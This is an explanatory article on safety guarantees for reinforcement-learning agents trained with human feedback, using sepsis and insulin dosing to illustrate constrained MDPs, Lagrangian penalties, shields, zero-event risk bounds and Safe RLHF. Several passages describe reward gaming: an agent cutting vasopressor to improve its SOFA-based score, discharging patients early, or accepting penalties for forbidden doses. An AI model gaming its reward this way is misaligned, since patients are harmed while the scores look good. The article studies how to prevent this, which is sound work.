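# Safety guarantees for agents that learn from human feedback in healthcare and other high-stakes settings

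## What is an agent that learns from human feedback, and what would it mean to guarantee its safety?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns to make a series of decisions. The program, which researchers call an agent, takes an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. For many tasks nobody can write a good scoring rule in advance, so people guide the agent by showing it what to do, grading its behaviour, picking the better of two attempts, or overruling it. This is called human-in-the-loop RL. Companies use its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to help train chatbots such as ChatGPT. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that all RL has people in the loop, since somebody always has to define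 the problem and decide when the agent is ready for use.

Medicine suits this kind of learning in one respect, because treatment is a series of decisions whose results show up later. But a wrong action can kill. A patient who gets the wrong dose for three hours may not recover, whereas a chatbot user who gets a bad answer can ask again. Before a hospital uses such an agent in patient care, it needs to know what guarantees hold for the agent's behaviour and under what conditions.

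### An agent that doses patients with sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimated that there were 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths in 2021, a pandemic year. Those deaths were nearly a third of all deaths worldwide.

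In severe cases blood pressure falls so low that the organs no longer get enough oxygen. Besides treating the infection, the two main ways to raise the pressure are to run fluid into a vein and to give vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), whose international panel writes the standard guidelines, suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low. The usual target is a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg. The panel wants frequent reassessment because both too little fluid and too much do harm.

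The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for starting with fluid and adding vasopressors later as "very low". For patients whose circulation is still poor after the first 30 millilitres per kilogram, it accepts either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid. This leaves room for a better rule, but it also means there is no agreed standard for judging an agent's doses hour by hour.

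An agent for treating sepsis might recommend a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor every hour. Sun and Tang (2025) trained agents like this on intensive-care records in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, and their set-up illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning.

The *state* is the patient's condition at a given moment. Sun and Tang describe it with 38 features, of which 33 change over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and five stay fixed. No list of measurements captures everything about a patient, so a neural network compresses the patient's history into a summary that is used in place of the true state.

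The *action* is a pair of doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressor. Each has five levels, so there are 25 possible actions. When each step lasts an hour, the fluid dose ranges from none to 500 millilitres or more, and the vasopressor dose from none to 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute or more.

The *reward* is the score, which here is 100 if the patient survives to discharge or to the end of the record, and 0 otherwise.

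The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up the rewards and counts later ones slightly less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ = 0.99

The length of the step also matters. Most earlier work on sepsis followed a 2018 system known as the AI Clinician in using four-hour steps, which can hide rapid changes in the patient. When Sun and Tang compared step lengths on past records, one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best overall results under one of their two training methods.

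The reward is harder to get right. Everyone wants the patient to survive, but survival is known only at the end and does not show which of several dozen doses helped. Some researchers therefore score the patient's condition during treatment. The sepsis environment in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a smoothed version of SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure, and adds a penalty for aggressive use of vasopressors. But SOFA grades circulation partly by how much vasopressor the patient is receiving, so an agent could improve its score by cutting the drug, whether or not the patient is any better. Zhao (2026) similarly warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that an agent rewarded for short hospital stays may learn to discharge patients too early.

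### Four kinds of human feedback

An agent can learn from human judgement instead of hand-written scores. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the main kinds of feedback, and most of them apply easily to the sepsis agent.

With *demonstrations*, an experienced doctor treats patients and the agent learns from the example. Researchers usually assume the demonstrator acts close to optimally, which is a strong assumption in medicine, where expertise and hospital protocols vary so much. With *ratings*, a doctor reviews part of a treatment and scores it, say from 1 to 10. With *pairwise comparisons*, the doctor sees two courses of treatment and picks the better one. Comparisons are popular because researchers assume people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones.

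*Interventions* happen while the agent is working. The doctor sees a proposed dose, stops it, and perhaps enters another. (Metz and colleagues define a similar kind of feedback, the correction, in which a person supplies an improved version of what the agent did.) An intervention protects the patient now and gives the agent an example to learn from. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, consider the amount of human work prohibitive for complex real-world tasks. They describe one attempt to reduce this work, in which researchers trained a second model to imitate the human's interventions.

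A rating is already a number and can serve as a training target directly. A comparison needs translating, and the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose a reward model, meaning a learned function that predicts how much people will like something, gives treatment course A a total score R(A) and course B a total score R(B). Then the probability that a person prefers A is

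P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

The number β describes how reliably people choose the course with the higher score. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, the chance that they choose the lower-scoring course approaches zero. At β = 1, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person picks A if the two scores are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 95% if A scores three points higher.

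To fit the reward model, researchers collect many comparisons and adjust the model until it gives the choices people actually made the highest possible probability (formally, they minimise the sum of −log P over the chosen options). The agent then trains against the finished reward model as if its output were the real score.

The formula depends only on the difference between R(A) and R(B), so adding 50 points to both changes nothing. A doctor who prefers A to B may think A is good care, or may think both would kill the patient but B would do so faster, and the comparison is the same in either case. Comparisons alone therefore do not fix a point below which treatment is unacceptable, and any limit on harm needs such a point.

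Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, applied the Bradley-Terry model to sepsis treatment, using records of 25,370 intensive-care stays. Asking doctors to compare thousands of cases would cost too much, so a language model read each patient's discharge summary and graded the course of illness from 1 (death after a rapid and possibly modifiable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). In each pair of cases, the one with the higher grade counted as preferred. Pairs with a wide gap between grades, and summaries with more information about sepsis, carried more weight. The resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, with mortality about the same as under rewards based on outcomes alone. The policies were tested only on past records and were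 not used to choose any patient's doses.

This is human feedback only in a loose sense. Three clinicians reviewed 150 of the summaries, but for the rest, the preference is a language model's interpretation of notes that doctors wrote for another purpose. Comparing two different patients also confuses poor treatment with more severe illness, since either can lead to a bad outcome.

### Advising or acting, fixed or still learning

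The same policy can carry very different risks depending on what it is connected to. The sepsis agent might show its recommendation on a screen and leave the decision to a doctor, or it might control the infusion pump. Zhao argues that more immediate and less reversible actions should require more evidence.

An agent that only advises doctors is not automatically safer than one that acts directly. Doctors may accept, change, delay or ignore its recommendations, so the patient's treatment depends on both the doctor and the agent. A guarantee about the recommendations does not by itself cover that treatment. When an agent controls a pump, its action is nearly the same thing as the patient's treatment, which makes the guarantee easier to state but far more dangerous to get wrong.

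Developers also have to decide what happens to the policy once it is in use. According to Retzlaff and colleagues, the agent can keep learning, keep a fixed policy, or return for retraining when its environment changes. If the policy is fixed, test results remain valid as long as patients and practice stay the same. An agent that keeps learning may change after it is tested, so earlier results apply only if someone can also show that its updates stay within safe bounds.

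### What a guarantee must specify

The claim "this agent is safe" is too vague to prove or refute. A usable guarantee has to specify several things, and the sepsis agent illustrates how many ways there are to specify each one.

Guaranteeing safety starts with defining harm. Many patients with sepsis die regardless of treatment, so a death alone does not show that the agent made a mistake. Narrower measures are easier to count, such as hours with blood pressure below the target, or fluid given to a patient whose lungs are already filling. But these are proxies, and a policy can keep them within limits while harming patients in other ways.

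The overall rate of harm can also be much lower than the rate for a particular group of patients. Suppose the agent causes serious harm in 1 patient in 1,000. If 5% of the patients have heart failure and all the harm falls on them, their risk is 1 in 50, even though the overall rate is still 1 in 1,000.

A guarantee may also involve two probabilities, which are easy to confuse. One is the chance that a given patient comes to harm. The other is the chance that the guarantee is false because the data behind it happened to be misleading.

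A safety guarantee for the finished policy does not cover the patients the agent treats while it is still learning. Gu and colleagues note that an agent learning by pure trial and error, without a model of its surroundings, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or one like it.

Finally, a guarantee depends on assumptions. Its proof may require that future patients resemble past ones, that the monitors give correct readings, that the people giving feedback judged well, or that a mathematical model of the patient is accurate. If one of these assumptions fails, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the ward.

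### Average, high-confidence and every-case limits

Let C be the harm a patient suffers under the agent's policy, and let d be the most harm that anyone will tolerate. There are three common ways to limit C using d, and some are much stronger than others.

**A limit on average harm** requires E[C] ≤ d, where E[C] is the expected harm across patients. Constrained optimisation, which maximises reward subject to such limits, usually uses this form. Suppose C is the number of hours a patient spends at dangerously low blood pressure and d is half an hour. A hundred patients meet the limit if each spends half an hour there, but also if 99 spend no time there and one spends 50 hours, which would probably be fatal. Zhao likewise notes that, in clinical use, a limit on expected harm may not be enough when a violation is rare but severe.

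**A high-confidence limit** deals with a different problem, which is that nobody knows E[C] exactly and has to estimate it from a finite amount of data. It requires that

Pr(the algorithm returns a policy with E[C] > d) ≤ δ

where δ is a small number chosen in advance. With δ = 0.05, if developers repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, at most about one run in 20 would hand over a policy that breaks the limit. This does not mean that 95% of patients are safe. The limit inside the brackets is still an average, and the patient with 50 hours of low pressure can still be hiding in it.

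**A limit that holds in every case** requires C ≤ d for each patient, or forbids certain actions outright. Engineers can enforce this by, for example, removing unsafe actions from the agent's options or replacing them with safe ones, but doing so requires a stronger assumption. Gu and colleagues describe one method that checks actions against a formal model and lets unsafe ones through if the model is wrong, and another that needs either an accurate model of the robot or a perfect controller. Nobody can predict how a particular patient will respond to norepinephrine as precisely as engineers can measure a robot arm. For the sepsis agent, an every-case limit is therefore realistic for what the agent does, such as never recommending more than a set dose, but much less realistic for what happens to the patient afterwards.

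Zhao advises against relying on a large penalty to teach an agent to avoid forbidden actions, because an optimising agent can accept the penalty in exchange for a larger reward. Suppose survival earns 100 points and giving more fluid to a patient with waterlogged lungs loses 20. An agent that estimates that the fluid will raise the chance of survival by 30 percentage points will give it. A penalty above 100 would prevent this in theory, since survival is never worth more than that. But the agent has to estimate the penalty from its data, and if the forbidden action rarely appears there, the estimate may be badly off. A rule that makes the action unavailable does not depend on that estimate.

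### How many uneventful cases bound a rare harm

Suppose the agent has treated 100 patients and none has suffered the harm in question. How reassuring is that?

If the true risk per patient is p and patients are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented this rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

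After 100 patients without an event, the upper limit on the risk is therefore still 3%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients without an event. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, describes 1,250 patients as feasible in about two years. If none of them had liver injury, the upper limit for that risk would have been 2.4 per 1,000. At the same pace, 30,000 patients would take about 48 years. Adding hospitals would shorten that time but would mix different patients and ways of working.

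The 3/n figure is an upper limit, and the most likely risk is well below it. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5n) as a best single estimate when no events have occurred in n cases. In one of their examples, a national audit found that about 1 in 100 sepsis cases ended in an avoidable death, and a hospital that had changed its procedures then had no such deaths among 50 patients. Their best estimate of the hospital's risk is 0.8%, slightly below the national rate. The upper limit is 6%, so the hospital cannot rule out that it has become worse.

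The rule also depends on what counts as a case and what counts as an event. An agent that makes hourly decisions might make 80 for one patient, so 375 patients would yield 30,000 decisions. Those decisions are not independent trials, because the hours of one patient's illness are closely connected, and n is still 375 for a bound on the risk per patient. A report of no events also means little unless researchers looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm. Researchers who follow patients for two days will miss damage that appears in the second week.

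The risk for a subgroup has to be calculated from the number of patients in that subgroup. If 1,500 of the 30,000 patients have heart failure, the data can show only that the risk for those patients is at most 1 in 500, no matter how good the overall record is. The calculation also assumes that the agent's policy stays the same. Each time the policy changes, n goes back to zero unless there is a separate argument that the old cases still apply.

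## Can an agent be held to a limit on harm while it pursues a goal?

An agent that maximises a single score will accept any harm that the score makes worthwhile. The usual remedy is to count harm separately and put a limit on it. Assume for now that the hospital can measure harm correctly. (An agent can also learn its limit from human judgements, which raises problems of its own that the next section covers.)

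### Separate totals for reward and harm

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A CMDP adds a cost c for the harm at each step and a limit d on the total. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the limit. One of the most popular is a limit on expected total cost:

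maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

For the sepsis agent, the cost might be 1 for each hour in which the patient's blood lactate is too high, and 0 otherwise. Lactate builds up when tissues get too little oxygen. Researchers have to choose the threshold, and two papers using the same database of intensive-care records chose different ones. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) set it at 4 millimoles per litre in the *MedGym* benchmark, while *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) set it at 8.5, so a level of 6 counts as too high in the first paper but not in the second.

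The discount γ also matters because it gives later harm less weight. If γ is 0.99 per hour, an hour of harm on the third day counts about half as much as one at the start. That may be tolerable for rewards, but it's hard to justify for injuries. The cost can have its own discount, and setting that discount at or very near 1 avoids the problem.

### A price on harm that rises and falls

The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, also called the primal-dual method. It merges reward and cost into one quantity, using a number λ (the multiplier) that is never negative:

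L = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy on a batch of patients, in practice simulated ones, and record the average reward and average cost.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward − λ × cost. Any ordinary RL algorithm can do this, because the combination is itself just a reward. That convenience is a large part of the method's popularity.
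3. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)), where η sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose survival earns 100 points, the harm is measured in hours of dangerously low blood pressure, the limit d is half an hour, and η is 2. The penalty λ starts at zero, so the agent at first ignores low pressure. If the first batch of patients averages 2.5 hours, λ rises to 4, and the agent now loses 4 points for each hour of low pressure. If the second batch averages 1.5 hours, λ rises to 6. If the third averages exactly half an hour, λ stays at 6. If a later batch averages less than half an hour, λ drops a little and the agent has more freedom again.

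A final λ of 6 means that loosening the limit d slightly would add about 6 points of reward, here 6 percentage points of survival, per extra hour allowed. A hospital might want to know that before choosing d.

The first two batches in this example had to break the limit, because the multiplier rises only when harm exceeds the limit. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports the same pattern. Early in training, the controller followed electricity demand closely but violated its temperature limits. It learned to stay within them as the multipliers grew.

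The penalty weight on harm can also overshoot. It keeps rising until average harm falls to the limit d, and by then it may be too high. The agent becomes overcautious, the weight falls, and the harm returns. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to these swings. The ordinary update only adds up past violations, so they made the weight also respond to the current violation and its rate of change. This damped the swings but did not fully solve the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the same oscillation, and tests it only in simulation.

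Proofs about these methods can be weaker than they look. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that earlier proofs allowed "error cancellations", in which extra caution in one round makes up for a violation in another. Such a proof covers a mixture of all the policies tried during training, but individual policies in the mixture may break the limit badly. In healthcare, extra caution later doesn't help patients who have already been harmed. Müller and colleagues gave the first algorithm of this type whose total violation provably grows more slowly than the number of rounds when cancellations don't count, though it still allows some violations during learning.

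Other methods aim to keep the agent within the limit throughout training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy used during learning keeps expected harm within the limit, though individual runs may still exceed it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, choose each update so that a policy that starts within the limit stays within it, apart from a margin for estimation error.

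Shrinking that margin takes a great deal of data. Suppose each run scores 0 or 1 for harm, and developers want the sampling error in the estimated risk to stay within one percentage point, with 95% confidence across 100 updates. Under the formula that Mestres and colleagues give, the developers would need at least 180,000 runs per update, or 18 million in all. In their own tests, on a humanoid robot and a small drone, Mestres and colleagues trained the agents in simulation and did not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

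### How an average hides concentrated harm

A policy that meets a limit on average harm can still be unacceptable if the harm is concentrated on a few patients. Suppose the limit is a 1% average risk of serious harm and the agent treats 1,000 patients. For 950 of them the risk is 0.2%, and for the other 50 it is 16%. The expected number of patients harmed is 1.9 + 8 = 9.9, so the average risk is 0.99% and the policy meets the limit, even though those 50 patients bear about 80% of the expected harm.

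Harm can be concentrated in one group of patients for reasons other than chance. If the same penalty applies to all harm, the agent avoids harm where doing so sacrifices little reward and accepts it where avoiding it would sacrifice a lot. When one group is difficult to treat safely, the agent may keep the most reward within the overall limit by protecting everyone else and letting the permitted harm fall on that group.

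Results from MedGym suggest that a limit on harm can protect patients unevenly. Wang and colleagues trained policies with a Lagrangian method and tested them on 70 simulated sepsis patients who were not used to train any shared policy. One policy, meant for all patients and acting at fixed intervals, kept lactate below 4 for 89% of the time on average, with a standard deviation across patients of 29 percentage points. With an average of 89%, the standard deviation can be at most about 31 points, which would require lactate to be below 4 all the time in 89% of patients and never in the other 11%. The result was close to that extreme, so most patients were safe nearly all the time and a minority were hardly ever safe.

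In a second test, on ten simulated patients with acute low blood pressure, the equivalent policy achieved an average pressure of 78 mm Hg, within the target range of 65 to 80. But the patients spent only 53% of the time at or above 65. The average was in range because high pressures in some patients, or at some hours, offset low ones.

### Limits on probabilities, tails and subgroups

A **chance constraint** limits how many patients may exceed a threshold:

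Pr(C > d) ≤ α

Here C is a patient's total harm and α is the largest share of patients who may exceed d. Of the 100 patients in the previous section, 99 had no low pressure and one had 50 hours, for an average of half an hour, which met the limit. The policy would fail a chance constraint that lets at most 0.5% of patients exceed two hours, since 1% of them did. With α at 1%, the policy would pass, even if that one patient had 300 hours, because a chance constraint doesn't account for how far a patient goes over the threshold.

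**Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR)** is the average harm among the worst-off share α of cases. For the same 100 patients, the worst 5% average 10 hours and the worst 1% average 50, so the policy would violate a two-hour CVaR limit at either level.

Neither a chance constraint nor CVaR helps with the 1,000 patients, where the harm is a single event that either happens or doesn't. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that if the cost is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of the event. A chance constraint on the event is therefore equivalent to a limit on the average cost. CVaR doesn't show how the risk is distributed among patients either. The worst 5% of outcomes include all 9.9 expected injuries, which gives a CVaR of about 20%, and it would be the same if all 1,000 patients faced a 0.99% risk. Detecting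 the difference would require ranking patients by their underlying risk, which nobody observes directly.

A separate limit for each subgroup, with its own cost total and multiplier, does help. If the 50 patients form a group with a 1% limit, their 16% risk exceeds it. This works only if someone has defined the group and the records identify its members. When patients share an unmeasured vulnerability, the average still hides their risk.

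All of these stricter limits need more data, for different reasons. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) show that for chance constraints, the safety part of the data requirement grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the gap between the allowed probability of a violation and the probability under the policies the learner has to match. If the limit is 1%, matching a policy with a true rate of 0.9% takes about four times as much data as matching one with a rate of 0.8%. They also prove that no algorithm in their setting can avoid this growth in the worst case. Their method tracks how much of the harm allowance each patient has already used, and it returns "unresolved" when the data cannot certify any policy.

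Optimising CVaR takes a lot of data because most samples contain little information about the worst cases. According to *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023), the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to 1/α, so focusing on the worst 5% (α = 0.05) multiplies this minimum by 20. A stricter version applies CVaR afresh at every step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) analyses an algorithm for this version whose sample requirement grows as 1/α², a factor of 400 at the same 5% level. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reduces the number of samples needed by deliberately generating more of the risky situations, and reaches levels as extreme as the worst 1%. This is possible in a simulator, but a hospital cannot choose to receive sicker patients.

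When a harm limit applies to a subgroup, only that subgroup's patients can be used to check it. By the 3/n rule, confirming a 1% limit takes about 300 patients with no event, which means about 6,000 admissions if the group makes up 5% of them. Detecting a large risk takes far fewer patients than ruling out a small one. If the risk is 16%, the chance that 50 patients all escape harm is about 1 in 6,000.

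In the extreme case, every state a patient can be in has its own penalty weight. There are far too many states to set each weight separately, so a neural network has to estimate them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network also gives high weights to safe states near dangerous ones.

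### Why a penalty is not an exclusion

The multiplier is still a penalty, even though training sets its size, so the agent can accept it in exchange for more reward, as with the fixed penalties that Zhao warns about. Setting the limit d to zero doesn't fully solve the problem. Because measured harm can't be negative, the multiplier then never falls, and it rises each time the agent takes a forbidden action, but only after the agent has taken it.

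A hard exclusion prevents an agent from ever choosing a given action. A policy network usually gives each action a numerical score and converts the scores into probabilities. Engineers exclude an action by setting its probability to exactly zero. Lowering its score by a finite amount is only a penalty, so the agent may still choose it. For example, suppose the network gives a dangerous dose a 99% probability and a safe one 1%. Subtracting 5 from the dangerous dose's score divides its odds by about 148, but the agent would still choose it 40% of the time.

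Exclusions also have a drawback, because they apply even to the rare patient for whom the forbidden dose is right. They suit rules that clinicians would never want to trade off against anything, such as not giving a drug to a patient with a known severe allergy to it. But the safety of most doses depends on the patient's state and on what happens next.

### How a shield decides what to block

A shield determines which actions are safe in each state and blocks the others while the agent is running. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a delivery drone, but insulin dosing is a simple medical example.

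The shield needs a **model of the environment** and a **safety rule**. Suppose that, in the model, the agent gives either one unit of insulin or none each hour. A unit has no effect in the first hour, then lowers blood glucose by 20 to 40 mg/dL over the second, and nothing else affects glucose. The safety rule is that glucose must never fall below 70 mg/dL.

The computation starts with the states that break the rule and works backwards, adding every state from which the patient's response could lead to one of them whatever the agent does. It repeats this with the enlarged set until there is nothing left to add. A patient at 100 with a unit about to take effect belongs in this set, because glucose could fall to 60 even if the agent withholds further insulin. The shield must therefore forbid that unit an hour earlier. At 120, the shield allows one unit if no insulin is pending, because glucose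 would fall to 80 at worst. If a unit is already pending, the shield forbids a second, because the two together could lower glucose to 40.

At run time, the shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) had already described both arrangements.

If the model is correct and the patient starts in a safe state, the agent never breaks the rule, even in its first hour of training. A multiplier cannot give this kind of guarantee, which covers every case. In a simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a shielded drone never collided with anything while it learned, whereas an unshielded drone learned to avoid collisions only after having some.

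A shield that treats every conceivable response as possible often rules out every action, so many shields work with probabilities. They allow an action if the chance of disaster within a set number of steps is below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the agent doesn't, its total risk can exceed the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a 10% limit over four steps and an action that carries a 10% risk each time. The shield allows the action at every step because the agent could always behave safely from then on, but an agent that takes it four times runs a total risk of 34%. Similarly, an hourly dosing agent that took a 0.1% risk at each of 80 decisions would expose the patient to a total risk of 7.7%.

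Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run, which limits the risk it may take later.

### When the model is wrong, missing or too large

The guarantee depends on the model. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, such as the fact that failing kidneys make insulin last longer, the shield will allow harmful doses. The shield also cannot correct a faulty glucose sensor. If no action is safe, no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues advise relaxing the safety requirement.

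The number of possible states is another obstacle. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods handle billions of states. The sepsis agent describes a patient using 33 features that change over time. If each had just five levels, there would be about 10²³ combinations. A shield needs only the features that affect safety, but a dozen or so features with five levels each produce about a billion states. The method also works best with the exact state as input, but nobody knows a patient's exact state. Shields for partly hidden states exist, but computing them is much harder.

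When there is no reliable model, developers can estimate one from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put a range around each estimated probability and build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. In three simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man, their shields met the required safety level, while shields built from single best estimates often fell short of it when data were limited. With small samples, however, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

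These experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. A modest sepsis model with 750 states and 25 actions has 18,750 combinations, so 1,000 samples of each would come to about 19 million. Collecting them on a ward would also mean giving every dose to patients in every condition, including the doses that the shield is supposed to prevent. (Later sections deal with learning by trial and error and with simulated patients.)

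### What a shield could encode about a drug dose

A shield can reliably enforce rules about the agent's own actions. It can cap the norepinephrine dose and the total fluid volume, limit how quickly the dose changes, and require a minimum interval between adjustments. If the fluid cap is 2,500 millilitres and the patient has had 2,200, the shield allows 300 more. Enforcing these rules requires accurate records and a working pump, but doesn't require predicting how the patient will respond.

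A rule such as "blood pressure must stay above 65" is harder to enforce. The shield would need a model of how far the pressure could fall after each dose, which varies between patients and from hour to hour. A model that covers every plausible response would rule out every dose, but one based on a typical response would fail to protect patients who respond differently.

Sepsis treatment also lacks a safe default action. A drone can land when its shield has no good options left, but withholding norepinephrine from a patient in shock is itself dangerous. A shield that blocks a dose may therefore harm the patient.

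Harm is easier to limit in diabetes, because stopping insulin and giving sugar usually averts the immediate danger of low glucose. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated eight constrained RL algorithms on simulated patients. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others. For seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time with glucose in the target range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points.

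They then added a shield that forecasts each patient's glucose up to two hours ahead and discourages doses likely to take it below 80, leaving a margin above the clinical limit of 70. For patients with type 2 diabetes using an insulin pump, the shield raised one Lagrangian method's time in range by 14 percentage points, to 93%. It did little for the worst controller, which kept glucose in range less than half the time.

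Kwon and colleagues also prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by more than the margin with probability at most α, then an action the shield permits takes the patient below 70 within the forecast period with probability at most α. This guarantee depends on the condition about forecast error. The forecasts were accurate on average, with a typical error of about 3 mg/dL, but the test data came from the same simulator as the training data. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

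The implemented shield is also looser than the one in the theorem. It lowers the scores of unsafe doses by a finite amount, so the agent can still choose them. It also switches off the forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. A patient whose glucose is 75 and falling therefore depends on the unshielded policy until it drops below 60. A fixed rule then stops all insulin and gives sugar.

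## What does a guarantee cover when the limit is learned from human judgements?

The limits described so far apply to things a hospital can measure, such as blood lactate or hours of low blood pressure. There is no such measure for whether a chatbot's advice about chest pain is dangerous, or whether a course of sepsis treatment was reckless given what the doctors knew at the time. People can judge such cases one by one, so researchers train a cost model to predict those judgements and then put a limit on the predicted cost. Any guarantee then applies to the predicted cost, which may differ from the harm people suffer.

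Most of this research is about chatbots, because raters can judge an answer just by reading it. The mathematics would be much the same for the sepsis agent, with a course of treatment in place of an answer, but none of the experiments below involved patients.

### Separate questions about helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic method. In ordinary RLHF, raters pick the better of two answers, so each rater has to decide how much danger is acceptable in a useful answer. Dai and colleagues asked about usefulness and danger separately. Their raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared two answers to the same prompt, choosing the more helpful one and, separately, the more harmful one. If the prompt asks how to commit a crime, detailed instructions might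 be both. Splitting the question also made raters agree slightly more often.

The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm judgements, both with the Bradley-Terry formula. Comparisons alone cannot fix the point at which harm becomes unacceptable, so the cost model also learned from the safe and unsafe labels. Dai and colleagues treated each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero. If Ĉ is an answer's predicted cost, then

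P(a rater labels the answer unsafe) = 1 / [1 + exp(−Ĉ)]

Raters are therefore equally likely to call an answer with Ĉ = 0 safe or unsafe.

Dai and colleagues wanted Ĉ ≤ 0 for every answer. RL methods cannot easily enforce that, so they limited the average instead and trained with the Lagrangian method. They started from Alpaca-7B, a chatbot with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and trained it in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers and added them to the training data. On a set of test prompts, the share of answers that raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. But the method puts no bound on the chance that a training run will produce a model that exceeds the limit.

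### A safety test that can reject the model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such a bound. They used the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2019. It covers learning algorithms that keep the chance of an unacceptable result below a level the user chooses. Here the requirement is

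Pr(the algorithm returns a model with E[Ĉ] > d) ≤ δ

This is the high-confidence limit from the first section, except that the predicted cost Ĉ has replaced the actual harm C. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set, and keep the test set out of training entirely.
2. Train a candidate model to be as helpful as possible under a deliberately pessimistic limit: average Ĉ + K × (standard deviation of Ĉ) ≤ d. The factor K is larger when δ is smaller or when there are fewer samples.
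3. Have the candidate answer the test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper bound on the average cost: U = average Ĉ + t × s/√m. Here m is the number of test answers, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution.
4. If U ≤ d, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

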